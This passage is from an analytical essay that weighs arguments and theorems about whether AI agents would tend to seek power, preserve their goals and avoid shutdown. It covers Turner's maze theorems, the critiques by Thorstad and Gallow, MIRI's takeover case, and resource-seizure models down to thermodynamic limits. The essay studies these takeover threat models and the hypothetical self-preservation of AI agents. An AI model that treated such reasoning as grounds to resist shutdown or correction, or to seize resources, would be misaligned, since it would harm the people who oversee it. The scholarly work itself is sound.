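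This fits a common view of what means-rationality requires. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Instrumental Rationality* describes a madman who wants to start a nuclear war and knows that he can do it only by pressing a certain button. If he intends to press it, his intentions are at least coherent, but they would be just as coherent if he stopped wanting the war.

When Southan posted the paper on LessWrong, one critic replied that Marian goes wrong when she decides not to press the button, because she still wants a blue wall then and knows that her decision will prevent it. The paper calls this the delay objection. It answers that a goal is unlike any other means. If Marian threw away her paint, she would fail the next day at something she still wanted. But if she drops the goal, she no longer has it when the wall stays white, so she hasn't failed at any goal of hers. The critic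 responds that Marian is irrational because she doesn't take a necessary step towards what she wants now, whatever she will want later.

Other commenters explained the disagreement with two formulas. Write V₀ for an agent's present utility function, Vₜ for the one it will have at a later time t, and sₜ for the state of the world at that time. An agent might maximise the expected value of

Σ V₀(sₜ),

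which scores the whole future by its present goal, or of

Σ Vₜ(sₜ),

which scores each moment by the goal it will have at that moment. Suppose the chess robot can either win ten games of chess tomorrow or become a draughts player and win ten games of draughts. The first formula gives 10 for staying as it is and 0 for changing, so the robot resists. The second gives 10 either way. In fact an agent that used the second formula would do better still by turning itself into something that wanted only to sit still, and would then get full marks every second.

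Southan says that the argument relies on neither formula. The argument is only that an agent could change its goals without breaking any rule of means-rationality, not that AIs will do so. He finds it plausible that future AIs will judge the future by their present goals. But that would be a fact about those particular AIs, and Omohundro and Bostrom wanted a conclusion about nearly any superintelligence, however alien.

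The critic seems to be right about Marian, because a choice can be criticized when she makes it. Omohundro's robot also avoids the timing problem. It wants to win as many games as possible over its whole future, so it has the same reason to resist a change of goal as to resist being unplugged. But the paper shows that this protection comes from how the robot scores the future, which intelligence alone doesn't guarantee. The philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow reached a similarly modest result in a different way. *The Veto Variable* (2026) reports his finding that an agent with randomly selected desires would be biased towards preserving them, but not guaranteed to do so.

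### Whether subgoals are safer than final goals

The drives sound alarming because the robot seems willing to do anything for more money or computing power. Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Instrumental Goals Are A Different And Friendlier Kind Of Thing*, reply that wanting something as a means limits how one gets it. Suppose somebody cares only about baking one chocolate cake. He has to buy cocoa powder, but he can't let the oven melt or the eggs break while he is out, because he still needs them. His subgoal of getting cocoa powder therefore comes with unstated limits on side effects. His final goal has no such limits, so he wouldn't mind if the oven melted once the cake was done.

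More of these limits apply in a restaurant. A chef who cares only about the restaurant's success doesn't know what the next customer will order, so she avoids wasting any ingredient that might be useful later. She also puts the eggs back where the other chefs will look for them. Every dish takes clean plates and counter space, so she has a reason to keep them available to everyone rather than hoard them. Wentworth and Lorell think this resembles corrigibility, which means that an AI lets people correct it and doesn't get in their way. They suggest building an AI with no final goal, which would treat everything it did as a subgoal and avoid interfering with the things that most agents need.

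One commenter objected that the chefs get along because they all want the restaurant to succeed. An AI that valued only generally useful things might convert the universe into batteries, computers and robots, and guard them from people. Wentworth and Lorell replied that it would convert things only where this didn't interfere with other agents' plans, and that it would leave the batteries where others could use them. They hope a mathematical theory of subgoals will show this, but they haven't worked one out yet.

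For an agent that does have a final goal, the limits protect only what serves that goal. The chess robot won't sell its processors to pay for a chess tutor or spend so long fortifying its power supply that it never plays, but it has no similar reason to spare the bank. Wentworth and Lorell themselves say that the chef in the example may be considerate to her colleagues and still not care what happens to a taxi driver in another city.

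*The Problem*, which MIRI last revised in December 2025, describes an AI with the goal of moving a ball up a hill. A person who gets in its way is an obstacle, just as a wall would be, and so is anyone who wants to shut the AI down or give it a different goal. MIRI argues that developers can't simply remove the tendency to overcome such obstacles, because it comes from the same persistence that makes an AI useful on long and difficult jobs. Behavior that looks like power-seeking in one setting would count as "good hustle" in another. Because control over resources helps with most goals, MIRI expects a powerful AI to come into direct conflict with humans.

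*MIRI's "The Problem" hinges on diagnostic dilution* accuses MIRI of throwing away information. Most whole numbers that a computer can store in 32 bits are above a million. A person's number of children can be stored in 32 bits, but it would be absurd to conclude that a stranger probably has more than a million children. The mistake is to replace "number of children" with the vaguer "number". The essay then describes an AI that builds football stadiums, which involves negotiating with planners and coping with unreliable suppliers. This AI certainly pursues goals. But even if most possible goal-pursuers would eliminate anyone who threatened them, it doesn't follow that this one would, because building a stadium doesn't require it.

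A commenter replied with a probability argument. Suppose that 99 per cent of goal-pursuing agents would eliminate threats but half of stadium builders would not. Then stadium builders can make up at most 2 per cent of goal-pursuing agents, since otherwise their peaceful half would exceed the 1 per cent of agents that are peaceful. The commenter doubted that AIs capable of long projects would be so unusual. The essay's author accepted both the arithmetic and its result. The systems that people would find useful may well be a tiny, untypical fraction of all imaginable goal-pursuing agents.

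This is a good reply to anyone who reasons directly from possible minds to actual machines. It doesn't refute MIRI's case, because MIRI also argues that developers can't reliably control which goals their systems acquire. The commenter who made the probability argument had earlier pointed out that building a stadium has a completion date, whereas an AI running one for maximum income would have far more use for power. The essay's author also makes an exception for AIs that must work under attack, such as in a war, because dealing with threats would be part of their job.

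## The maze with an off switch and the power-seeking theorems

The argument about stadium builders depended on what most goal-pursuing agents would do, which is hard to settle without some way of counting goals. *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) provides one, and proves that in certain simplified environments, most goals give a perfectly rational agent reason to keep its options open. A machine that is permanently off has no options, so most goals also give it reason to avoid its off switch.

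### A small maze

The environments are Markov decision processes, which consist of states, the actions available in each state, and rules that determine where each action leads, with certainty or with set probabilities. The next state depends only on the current state and action. A reward function assigns a number to every state, and the agent receives the number for its current state at each step. A discount rate γ (gamma), between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less, so a reward of 1 two steps from now counts as γ². An optimal policy is a rule for choosing actions that maximizes total discounted reward.

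One of the team's examples is a tiny maze. From the start, the agent can go left, go right or enter a state it can never leave, which stands for being shut down. The doors on the left and right are one-way. The right-hand door leads to two rooms, and the agent can stay in either one or move between them. The left-hand door also leads to two rooms, but the agent can stay in only one of them and has to step straight back out of the other.

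The layout of the maze represents physics here, because it fixes what each action can achieve. The reward function represents the final goal, and it can be any assignment of numbers to states, including one that ranks being off above everything else. The theorems therefore assume something like orthogonality, so they can be used to show how physics shapes subgoals but not to show that it rules out any final goal.

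Turner and his co-authors give a formula for power, the ability to achieve a wide range of goals. For a state s,

POWER(s, γ) = ((1 − γ) / γ) × E[V*(s, γ) − R(s)].

R(s) is the reward for being in s, V* is the largest total discounted reward the agent could collect from s onwards, and E is an average over many possible reward functions. The formula subtracts R(s) because the agent is already in s and cannot change that reward. The factor at the front turns the total into something like an average per step. Without it, the result would grow without limit as γ approached 1.

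Suppose each state's reward is a random number between 0 and 1. An agent that is off gets the same reward at every step. That reward averages 1/2, so the agent's power is 1/2. An agent in one of the right-hand rooms can settle in whichever of the two has the higher reward. The larger of two random numbers averages 2/3, so its power is 2/3. In the left-hand room where the agent can stay, its power is about 0.59 if γ is 0.9. It can also visit a second room from there, but only every other step.

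These figures depend on which reward functions go into the average. If the average included only a reward function that gave 1 for being off and 0 for everything else, the off state would have the most power in the maze. Turner and colleagues wanted a result that didn't depend on a convenient choice of reward functions.

### Counting goals by shuffling them

Their solution is to compare each goal with shuffled versions of itself. A goal assigns a reward to each state, and rearranging those rewards among the states in every possible way gives a family of goals. The team says an option is better for "most" goals if, in every such family, it is better for at least as many goals as it is worse for.

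If a goal makes going left the better choice, swapping the cards on the left with those on the matching states on the right produces a goal that makes going right better, because the agent can do on the right everything it could have done on the left. So every goal that favours left has a partner that favours right. Some goals that favour right have no such partner, because an agent can settle in either of the right-hand rooms but in only one of those on the left. More goals therefore favour right than left.

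Turner and colleagues prove two general results in this way. First, if the things an agent could do from state A include a copy of everything it could do from state B, then A gives the agent at least as much power as B for most distributions of reward. Second, if two actions lead to separate regions, and one region contains a copy of the other, then going to the larger region is optimal for most reward functions.

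Real environments rarely contain such exact copies, so the team also proved a result for agents that care only about their average reward over an endless future. That average depends on where the agent ends up, not on the route it takes.

Suppose an agent can end up in any one of five states, one of which is the off state. Five different rewards can be assigned to these states in 120 ways, and the off state gets the highest reward in 24 of them. Shutdown is therefore best in one-fifth of the cases, and the agent does better to keep running in the rest. This result doesn't depend on any special penalty for being off. The same reasoning applies to the video game Pac-Man when going left means being killed by a ghost and going right leaves thousands of other futures open. Most reward functions favour escaping, although hardly any resemble the game's usual score.

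These results don't follow automatically from the definition of power, because a move that leads to more power isn't always more likely to be optimal. In the paper's counterexample, one move leads to a state with power 3/4 and another to a state with power 2/3, but with random rewards the move to the less powerful state is optimal two times out of three. This can happen because power measures how much reward an agent could get on average, so a few large gains can raise it without making the move optimal more often.

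The team cautioned that none of this proves that a superintelligence would seek power, but they conjectured that far-sighted optimal agents would accumulate resources at the expense of others. In his doctoral thesis, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence*, Turner (2022) went further, predicting that most possible formal objectives would give a highly intelligent AI an incentive to take over the world.

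### Dreamland

Suppose 16 harmless states replace the off state. The agent can move freely among them but can never leave them. There are now 20 places to end up instead of five. If the rewards are still interchangeable, one of the harmless states is best in 16 cases out of 20. By the same reasoning that showed 80 per cent of goals favour staying on, 80 per cent now favour moving to the harmless states for good.

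The philosopher David Thorstad calls a region like this Dreamland in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (June 2026). He thinks it leaves defenders of the theorems with two unattractive replies. They can accept that most agents would enter Dreamland, in which case designers can remedy the danger just by telling their machines about it. Or they can say that a sophisticated agent would notice that the different ways of counting sheep are much alike and value them all equally. But then Dreamland is no more attractive than a single off state, and the number of states no longer matters.

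The result depends heavily on that number. If all 16 harmless states must share one reward, Dreamland is best in only 1 case in 5, the same as the off state. But if an agent may treat those states as one, it may also treat the four states outside as one. An agent that cares only whether it is on or off has two outcomes to compare, so shutdown is best in 1 case in 2. The mathematics doesn't determine which grouping is right.

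A defender could reply that the world contains many more differences outside a sheep-counting machine than inside one, and that agents are likely to care about some of them. This is plausible, but the theorem doesn't establish what agents care about. A better reply is that Dreamland needs no electricity, while a real machine that wanted to count sheep forever would have the chess robot's reasons to guard its power supply, because no physical place is cut off from everything else as a region of the maze can be. So Dreamland refutes the counting argument, but real machines would still have the ordinary reasons to want resources.

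### What would help and what an agent will pursue

Bostrom's statement of the convergence thesis begins with the observation that certain things would help with a wide range of goals, and infers that many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. Thorstad (2024), in *What power-seeking theorems do not show*, separates these claims and adds another that the warnings about AI need:

- Power would help agents to achieve a wide range of final goals.
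- A wide range of intelligent agents are likely to pursue power.
- They are likely to pursue it to a degree that would permanently and catastrophically disempower humanity if they succeeded.

Money would help Thorstad achieve many of his goals, but he says he wouldn't rob a bank tomorrow even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people, fairness and the law. Most people seek money to some extent. Very few seek control of the whole world, and Thorstad doubts that this is only because they expect to fail. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne similarly argue that a state that seeks power may not try to obliterate all its rivals, since it may give at least a little weight to the welfare of the people who live in them.

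Even an agent with no scruples can have reason not to seek power. In *Instrumental Divergence*, Gallow says that being a billionaire might help him, but he is unlikely to try to become one because he values the time it would take more than the wealth. Whether something is worth pursuing depends on what the agent would have to give up, the chance of success and what else it could be doing. People who say that an AI "will be incentivised" to gain power may mean that power would be useful to it, or that seeking power would be rational for it. The first is much easier to show. A common answer is that superintelligence would make the drawbacks small, but Gallow replies that a drawback is something an agent doesn't want, and under orthogonality we aren't supposed to assume what that is.

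The maze theorems bear on these claims less directly than the papers' titles suggest. They show that an optimal agent would often avoid shutdown. Thorstad points out that this would help explain why nobody could stop an AI that was already trying to disempower humanity, but not why the AI would try. Power in the team's sense also isn't necessarily power over anyone, since an agent could seek the best possible position for saving the whales.

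His most damaging objection is that the shuffled versions of an agent's values are evidence about its behaviour only if it could easily have ended up with one of them. An agent that values being off at 3, the rooms on the left at 2 and the rooms on the right at 1 will shut itself down. Most ways of shuffling those values would make it keep running, but it acts on the values it has.

Thorstad uses himself as an example. He can help an old lady across the street, which he values at 1, or rob her, which he values at −100. Swapping the numbers would make him a robber, but he doesn't think he came close to having the swapped values. He could also blackmail or murder her. Adding these options increases the number of ways to shuffle his values that favour crime, but doesn't make him more likely to commit one. Most of the goals produced by shuffling a machine's values might be similarly unlikely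 to arise if the people training it want it to behave well.

Turner and colleagues were aware of this gap. They write that some of the shuffled goals may be more likely than others in practice, and that designers usually try to specify a good reward function. They add that it may be hard to find one that doesn't encourage power-seeking. That may well be true, but it needs a separate argument. Thorstad objects that theorems which assume nothing about the designers can't provide one. He makes the same objection to an older theorem by Tsvi Benson-Tilsen and Nate Soares, in which an agent moves resources between regions of a universe.

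Two of Thorstad's objections seem weaker. The first is that the theorems treat an agent as wise enough to defeat humanity but model it with tools too simple for human thought. But a reward function records only an agent's preferences, which could be simple even if its mind is very complicated. The second is that the theorems ignore morality, although even existing systems reproduce many human moral judgements. To illustrate how well such systems understand instructions, *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* recounts a conversation with OpenAI's GPT-4o. Thorstad told it to imagine being a superintelligence whose only aim was to cure cancer quickly, and asked whether it would give everyone tumours to speed up the research. It refused and gave sensible moral reasons. But Dung's distinction between understanding morality and caring about it applies here too. The answer shows that the model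 could recognise an atrocity, but only tests of how such models act can show whether they would avoid committing one.

### Desires drawn at random

Gallow investigates what we should expect an agent to pursue if we know nothing about its desires. He imagines a superintelligence called Sia and represents her desires by giving each possible world a number, which is higher the more that world satisfies her. He draws these numbers at random, describes a decision, and works out how likely each act is to be the rational one. If Sia has n acts to choose from and one of them has more than a 1/n chance of being rational, he says she is biased towards it. This is a low bar, since with four acts a 30 per cent chance is enough.

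Gallow still finds no general bias towards survival, cognitive enhancement, new technology or resources, which make up most of Bostrom's list. For any two acts with different expected consequences, infinitely many possible desires favour each. If Sia has to choose once and for all between being shut down and carrying on in some fixed way, her random desires are as likely to favour one future as the other.

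Gallow finds that Sia leans towards acts that leave less to chance, as well as towards keeping her desires. Suppose she can have outcome A for certain, outcome B for certain, or a gamble spread over thousands of outcomes. If each outcome has a random value between 0 and 1, the gamble is worth about 1/2, because its outcomes average out. It is the best option only if A and B are both worth less than 1/2, which happens in 1 case in 4. A and B are each best in 3 cases in 8. Sia is therefore least likely to choose the gamble, even though it is worth as much on average as A or B.

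She also leans towards acts that give her more choices later because, much as with the agent in the maze, more of her possible plans begin with them. But such acts can also leave more to chance, so the two tendencies may conflict. In a discussion of a draft of the paper, Gallow said he had no idea which would be stronger in a decision a commenter had described. He also distinguishes having more choices from having more power in the ordinary sense. More choices take longer to consider, and other people may resent someone who has more choices than they do.

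Gallow's results depend on the strong assumption that how much Sia likes one world is independent of how much she likes any other. Real desires don't seem to work like that. Someone who wants a blue wall will usually want it whether or not it rains in Peru. If a desire covers a large group of similar worlds, whatever helps bring about any world in the group serves the desire, and money or energy might do that for many groups at once. Gallow accepts that his probability distribution over desires is the natural place to object. He asks in reply what distribution the objector would use instead, since claims about what "most" agents want mean little without one.

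### When power is almost absolute

Tarsney assumes less than Gallow. His random agent maximises expected utility. The process that assigns its utilities doesn't favour any outcome in advance, doesn't rule out any pattern of utilities, and practically never produces an agent that is indifferent to everything. The utilities of different outcomes needn't be independent. His agents also care about final outcomes rather than collecting a reward at each step, so his results don't rely on the special form of the maze.

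He treats power as the range of things an agent can bring about, including the probabilities it can give to different outcomes. If one position lets an agent do everything another does and more, a random agent is more likely to choose it, though it may not be certain to, because the extra possibilities may be of no use to it. But if the better position extends what the agent can do in every direction, as extra money or computing power roughly might, practically every agent will choose it. Such an agent would even accept a small risk of a bad outcome to reach it.

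Tarsney thinks this gives some support to survival as a subgoal. A dead agent can't do anything, whereas a living one could get the same result by doing nothing, and has other options too. But if Gallow's Sia wants a world in which she doesn't exist, she can't get it by staying alive and doing nothing. Tarsney says his argument involves some idealisation, and it works best for agents that care about the world and not about whether they are in it.

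Few real choices are so one-sided, and his negative result concerns the rest. Suppose an agent can choose between two positions, each of which can lead to the same four outcomes. In the first, it can rule out any one outcome, leaving the other three equally likely. In the second, it can raise the chance of any one outcome to 1/2, leaving the others at 1/6 each. An agent that is easy to please gives three of the outcomes a utility of 1 and the fourth 0. Its expected utility is 1 in the first position, where it can rule out the bad outcome, but only 5/6 in the second. An agent that is hard to please gives one outcome a utility of 1 and the rest 0, so it gets 1/3 in the first position and 1/2 in the second. Predicting which position a random agent would prefer therefore requires knowing which kind of agent is more common.

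Both agents would want absolute power, which is the ability to bring about any outcome for certain. Suppose that if they do nothing, each of the four outcomes is equally likely. Doing nothing is then worth 3/4 to the easily pleased agent and 1/4 to the other. Suppose they can instead take a gamble that gives absolute power if it succeeds and the worst outcome if it fails. The agent that is hard to please will accept if the chance of failure is below 3/4, and the easily pleased one will accept if it is below 1/4. With a 20 per cent chance of failure, both will accept. Near-absolute power is almost as attractive, so the prediction doesn't depend on absolute power being possible.

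An agent surrounded by equals is harder to predict, because seeking power is then risky and means giving up other things, such as a quiet life. An agent's prospects may also already be so good that no gamble could improve them much. Power need not come at anyone else's expense, either. Tarsney imagines friends ordering a pizza. They all want mushrooms and green peppers, but each would give way to anyone who suggested something else, so every one of them has absolute power over the pizza. Agents with conflicting aims who won't give way have to compete, and he leaves others to work out when seeking power would then mean disempowering somebody.

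He adds that exact probabilities may hardly matter to anyone worried about catastrophe, since a 50 per cent chance that the first superintelligence would seek power is alarming enough. But he doesn't argue that the goals of real AIs will be anything like random. Those goals might predictably include values that make power unattractive to the AI, or make the AI safe to trust with it.

### Imperfect agents and trained ones

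Unlike real agents, the agent in the maze never overlooks a better plan. Turner and colleagues acknowledge that assuming optimality can give odd results. For example, some policy would have a person buy the winning lottery ticket, but it would be strange to say that the person therefore has the power to win the lottery.

Turner and Tadepalli (2022), in *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*, show that the counting argument doesn't require optimal agents, only a way of making decisions that somebody can redirect by changing its settings. Suppose Pac-Man can run into a ghost, reach an apple or reach a cherry, and that these are worth 10, 5 and 0 in some order. If he chooses the most valuable outcome, he dies under two of the six possible orders and survives under four. If he instead follows a dial numbered 1 to 6 and dies only when it points to 1, he survives under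 five of the six settings. If every setting that leads to death can be shuffled into n different settings that lead to survival, with no overlaps, the settings that lead to survival outnumber those that lead to death by at least n to 1. The theorem doesn't apply to a Pac-Man who runs into the ghost whatever the settings are.

"Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend to Seek Power" argues that better training methods are easier to redirect. In the adventure game *Montezuma's Revenge*, an older learning algorithm called DQN never gets out of the first room, so no choice of rewards can make it fetch something from another room. A better algorithm might be able to reach both a key in the first room and a sword further on. The agent would then stay in the room if the key were worth more, and leave if the sword were. People want AI systems that they can direct to many tasks, and on this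 account the same flexibility makes those systems tend to take similar intermediate steps. This is close to MIRI's view that dangerous persistence and useful persistence are the same thing.

The direction of the tendency still depends on what the settings refer to. At the start of the game, the player can move in four directions or jump. Suppose climbing down the ladder is the only way to survive. If the settings give a random value to each final outcome, the agent will climb down under most of them, because many more outcomes lie that way. If they give a random value to each immediate action, the agent will do something else four times out of five, and die. Turner and Tadepalli consider the second case less worrying and less useful in practice. They count all the rearrangements of a setting equally, so their results don't establish which settings people will choose or what goals the resulting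 agents will have.

Krakovna and Kramar (2023), in *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents*, account for training. They assume that the agent has learned a goal that would have made it behave as it did in training, and that all such goals are equally likely. Their example is CoinRun, a game in which agents learned to reach a coin that was always at the end of the level. Wanting the coin and wanting to reach the end would both have produced this behavior. When researchers moved the coin, the agent ignored it and ran to the end.

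Krakovna and Kramar then put the agent in an unfamiliar situation where it can shut down or carry on, and where it can't return to any state it saw in training. Its training places no limits on the rewards of these new states. Any goal that makes shutdown best can be turned into one that makes the agent carry on by swapping the reward for being off with the reward of a state the agent can visit repeatedly. This works because, in this model, the off state gives its reward only once. If n states can be used for the swap, at least n/(n + 1) of the goals that fit the training favour avoiding shutdown. With four such states, the minimum is four goals in five, as in the maze.

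The proof also assumes that the agent cares a good deal about later rewards and that no reward is negative. If carrying on meant a long series of penalties, being off might be the better choice. The most doubtful assumption is that every goal that fits the training is equally likely. Training that leaves many goals possible may still make some of them much more likely than others. In CoinRun, for example, an agent that runs to the end of a new level has carried over a simple rule from its training, rather than drawing a fresh reward for each unfamiliar state as the proof requires.

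Turner has since concluded that studying optimal policies was misguided, and that he did much less useful work because he didn't accept this sooner. A colleague had already told him this, arguing that an optimal policy for anything like the real world would be impossibly complicated. An optimal human, for instance, would probably be born knowing an enormous amount, which doesn't help predict what actual humans do. Turner also came to think that reward only adjusts the network during training and isn't a description of what the trained agent wants.

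He still thinks we can learn something interesting from the theorems about the goals that an agent might represent internally and use in planning. Whether the theorems apply to real systems then depends on what kinds of goals training produces. The same colleague suggested that neural networks might be very good at learning to follow rules but very bad at learning to plan for outcomes. In that case, agents trained on almost any reward function could do well without acquiring the subgoals on Bostrom's list.

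## The agent on an energy budget and what thermodynamics decides

The agent in the maze uses no resources to move from room to room, but a real agent uses resources in everything it does, and the amount a subgoal requires may determine whether it is worth pursuing. *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals* (Benson-Tilsen and Soares, 2016) models an agent that has to find the resources for its own plans.

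The model's universe consists of separate regions. At each step, the agent divides its resources among the regions and acts in each one. The resources it puts into a region determine what it can do there. Some actions use up resources and others produce them. A resource can be energy, matter, a technology or the means to travel through space. The agent scores the final state of each region and follows the plan with the highest total score. It is indifferent to a region if it gives every possible state of that region the same score.

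### Two regions in numbers

Benson-Tilsen and Soares illustrate the model with a toy world called the Bit Universe. Each region is a row of cells, and each cell contains a 0, a 1 or an X. The agent can burn a 0 or a 1, which gives it one unit of energy and permanently turns the cell into an X. It can also spend one unit to turn a 0 into a 1. Suppose there are two regions of four cells each. The agent wants as many 1s as possible in the first region, which starts as 0000, and is indifferent to the second, which starts as 0101.

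If the agent ignores the second region, it has to burn two of its own cells to convert the other two, and scores 2. If it burns all four cells in the second region, it can convert all four of its own and score 4. So it burns the second region, even though destroying the pattern there is not one of its goals.

The agent would have no reason to do this if the first region already read 1111, because it would have no use for the energy. It might also stay at home if the journey took too much energy. Suppose it must burn some of its own cells to make the journey. If the journey takes one unit, the agent has three cells left to convert, and a score of 3 still beats the 2 it would get at home. If the journey takes three units, it has only one cell left to convert, so it stays at home, even though the second region would have supplied four units.

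Under the general theorem, every optimal plan takes resources from a region to which the agent is indifferent if two conditions hold. The agent must be able to get them without a permanent loss of resources, as when solar panels eventually generate as much energy as went into making them. It must also be able to use them to do better elsewhere than it could without them. If only the first condition holds, some optimal plans take the resources and others may not.

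The agent can destroy the pattern 0101 in the second region even if it cares about that region. If a 1 there were worth a tenth as much as a 1 in the first region, the agent could score at most 3.2 by keeping the two 1s, so it would burn them to score 4. If a 1 there were worth twice as much, the agent would turn the whole region into 1111. People who lived in the second region and liked it as it was would need an agent that valued the pattern itself.

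Benson-Tilsen and Soares use the model to answer the physicist Frank Tipler, who argued that resources are so abundant that powerful machines would leave humanity alone. Richer regions elsewhere give an agent no reason to spare the Earth if it can exploit both. An average square metre of land receives about 10⁷ joules of sunlight a day and holds about 10⁸ joules of chemical energy in living matter, so anyone who expects machines to ignore this energy has to show that collecting it would use more resources than it yields. An agent in the model may trade with humans, but only while trade brings in more than taking their resources would.

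The theorems are easy to prove, as Benson-Tilsen and Soares acknowledge, because the model assumes so much. The agent always finds the best plan. It stands outside the universe it acts on, so it has no body to repair or protect. It also gives no weight to moral constraints unless someone builds them into its scores, which leaves open Thorstad's question of whether real agents would want resources enough to disempower people for them. But the model does show how much depends on the resources each action requires.

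### The price of erasing a bit

In the real universe, physics sets the prices. The physicist Rolf Landauer found in 1961 that one very common operation in computing has a minimum price that no engineer can lower. To erase a bit is to reset a memory cell to 0 whether it held a 0 or a 1. Two possible states become one, which lowers the cell's entropy, a measure of how many microscopic arrangements are compatible with what an observer sees. The second law of thermodynamics says that total entropy can't fall. The surroundings must therefore gain at least as much entropy as the cell loses, and they normally gain it as heat. Chattopadhyay, Misra and colleagues (2025), in *Landauer Principle and Thermodynamics of Computation*, give the minimum heat Q for one bit as

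Q = kT ln 2,

where T is the temperature of the surroundings in kelvin and k is Boltzmann's constant, about 1.38 × 10⁻²³ joules per kelvin.

At 300 K, roughly room temperature, the limit is 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ joules, so one joule is enough for about 3.5 × 10²⁰ erasures. At 2.7 K, the temperature of the faint radiation that has filled space since soon after the Big Bang, the limit is 2.6 × 10⁻²³ joules, so one joule is enough for about 3.9 × 10²² erasures, about 110 times as many.

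*Photons = Tokens* (2026) estimates that modern logic gates give off between a thousand and a million times as much heat as this limit requires each time they switch. A superintelligence might design much better hardware, but no amount of intelligence would get it past the limit itself. The physicist James Clerk Maxwell imagined a demon that watches the molecules in a box of gas and opens a door to let fast ones through one way and slow ones the other. One side would heat up and the other would cool, and the difference could drive an engine. The demon uses its knowledge of the molecules to get energy, but it can't gain any overall. It has to record what it sees, and Charles Bennett showed in 1982 that clearing its memory for the next round takes at least as much energy, on average, as it has gained.

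Under Landauer's formula, the minimum energy needed to erase a bit depends on temperature but not on the agent's goal. At 300 K, it is the same for a machine that counts paperclips as for one that plans hospitals. Both machines therefore have the same reason to care about temperature, which raises the question of what an agent with a very long future should do about it.

### Waiting for a colder universe

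Sandberg, Armstrong and Ćirković (2017), in *That is not dead which can eternal lie*, suggest that an agent with a limited energy budget should stay dormant until the universe is colder. As the universe expands, its background radiation cools, and in about 1.4 trillion years the temperature will approach a floor of about 2.7 × 10⁻³⁰ K. A joule could then erase about 10³⁰ times as many bits as it can in space today. At that rate, the energy in the Earth's mass would power more computation than someone could get now by converting the whole observable universe to energy.

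A civilisation can avoid many erasures by keeping every intermediate result of a calculation, copying out the answer and then running the calculation backwards to return the machine to its starting state. But it eventually has to correct errors and clear memory, and Landauer's limit applies to those erasures. Sandberg and his co-authors conclude that a civilisation that wants to compute as much as possible should spread out, secure its resources and then wait. They call this aestivation, the word for sleeping through a hot season, and offer it as a possible explanation for why nobody has seen any aliens.

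The full factor of 10³⁰ can't be achieved in practice, because a civilisation's own work heats it, and at the lowest temperatures it would need about 10¹⁷ years to radiate away the heat from a single erasure. The paper's more realistic plan is to start at about 10⁻⁸ K, some 270 billion years from now, and to run a civilisation the size of a galactic supercluster on the output of one large power station. That civilisation would perform about 10⁹³ erasures.

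The plan suits many final goals, such as creating as many happy minds or as much knowledge as possible. Sandberg and colleagues assume that nearly all such goals benefit from more resources and more information processing. They also describe goals that would change the plan. Because the expansion of the universe will eventually cut distant groups of galaxies off from one another, a civilisation that values knowledge only when all of it can share that knowledge would have little reason to settle beyond one supercluster. A civilisation that values happiness wherever it occurs would have reason to go much further. One that cares little about the distant future would not wait. Waiting would also be safe only if the civilisation had settled its internal quarrels and could guard its resources against competitors while dormant.

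The paper also tries to infer what aliens want from what astronomers see. Aliens who valued keeping as much matter as possible within reach of one another would have to haul galaxies together, which would be very visible. Nobody has observed this, so any sleeping civilisation nearby probably doesn't have that goal, or doesn't hold it strongly enough to act on it. Given what physics would lead each kind of alien to do, the observations limit which goals fit the evidence, but they don't make the galaxy-hauling goal impossible.

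### Why there may be no need to wait

Bennett, Hanson and Riedel (2019), in *Comment on 'The aestivation hypothesis for resolving Fermi's paradox'*, argue that the plan rests on a mistake. They accept Landauer's formula but object to the assumption that the entropy from erased bits has to go into the background radiation. It can go into anything that isn't yet as disordered as it could be, and the present universe is full of such things.

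On their account, the resource an agent uses up is negentropy, the gap between a system's entropy and the highest entropy it could have with the same energy. One bit of negentropy is enough to erase one bit of memory at any temperature. Take two metal blocks, one at 400 K and the other at 100 K, each of which needs one joule to warm by one degree. An ideal engine running between them can power the erasure and move the memory's entropy into the colder block until both blocks are at 250 K. This erases about 4.7 × 10²² bits. The temperature of outer space doesn't affect this number, so a civilisation gains nothing by waiting for space to cool. It also loses nothing by erasing the bits now, because it can still use the two warm blocks against a colder sky later.

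Waiting helps only when a civilisation controls all the matter it can reach and has used up every difference within it. The only remaining difference is then between the civilisation's matter and the sky, and the number of bits it can erase grows as the sky gets colder. Even then, the civilisation could use any spare matter to build a large empty box, trap some of the cold background radiation inside and run an engine between the box and its own warmer matter. So Bennett and colleagues find that the universe's cooling gives an agent one more reason to seize as much matter as possible, including matter that is otherwise useless.

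They don't claim to settle the question for the real universe. Their model treats the background radiation as endless and cooling over time, and they point out that a civilisation might be able to reach only a finite amount of it, which would undermine both sides' conclusions. But their objection to the original argument seems right, because that argument depends on treating the background as the only place to put entropy.

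The dispute resembles the power cut in the office because it could change what a civilisation does without changing what it wants. A civilisation that accepted the first paper would go dormant, and if it later accepted the second, it would start work. The same is true of agents with no interest in computing. Bennett, Hanson and Riedel mention a civilisation that wants to arrange matter into galaxy-sized works of art. Friction uses up its negentropy just as errors use up a computer's, so it has the same reasons to act now or to wait.

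Both plans also involve thrift. The sleeping civilisation would prefer not to lose matter or energy that it could use later. The busy one spends its negentropy, but gets all the use it can from heat before letting it escape into the sky. To either civilisation, a star shining into empty space is a waste, unless it values stars for their own sake. Bennett and colleagues hope that a powerful civilisation might keep a few stars burning as public art, which would use only a small fraction of its resources.

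### From a bacterium's heat to the will of the universe

Some people believe that thermodynamics decides much more than timing and cost. They usually start from the work of the physicist Jeremy England, who asked how much heat a living thing must give off to copy itself. England (2012), in *Statistical Physics of Self-Replication*, compares the chance that one bacterium becomes two with the tiny chance that the process runs backwards, so that one of the two falls apart into the food it came from. The harder a process is to reverse, the more entropy it must produce. If p is the probability of the reverse process, Q the heat given off and ΔS the change in the system's own entropy, measured in units of k, then

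Q/kT + ΔS ≥ ln(1/p).

A replicator that copies itself quickly and falls apart slowly must give off more heat. England estimated that the gut bacterium *E. coli*, dividing every 20 minutes, gives off less than three times the minimum. He also compared RNA and DNA. An RNA molecule that doubles every hour must give off at least 7 kilocalories per mole, and the reaction that drives it releases about 10. DNA lasts millions of times longer, which raises the minimum to 16, so it couldn't copy itself at that speed using the same reaction.

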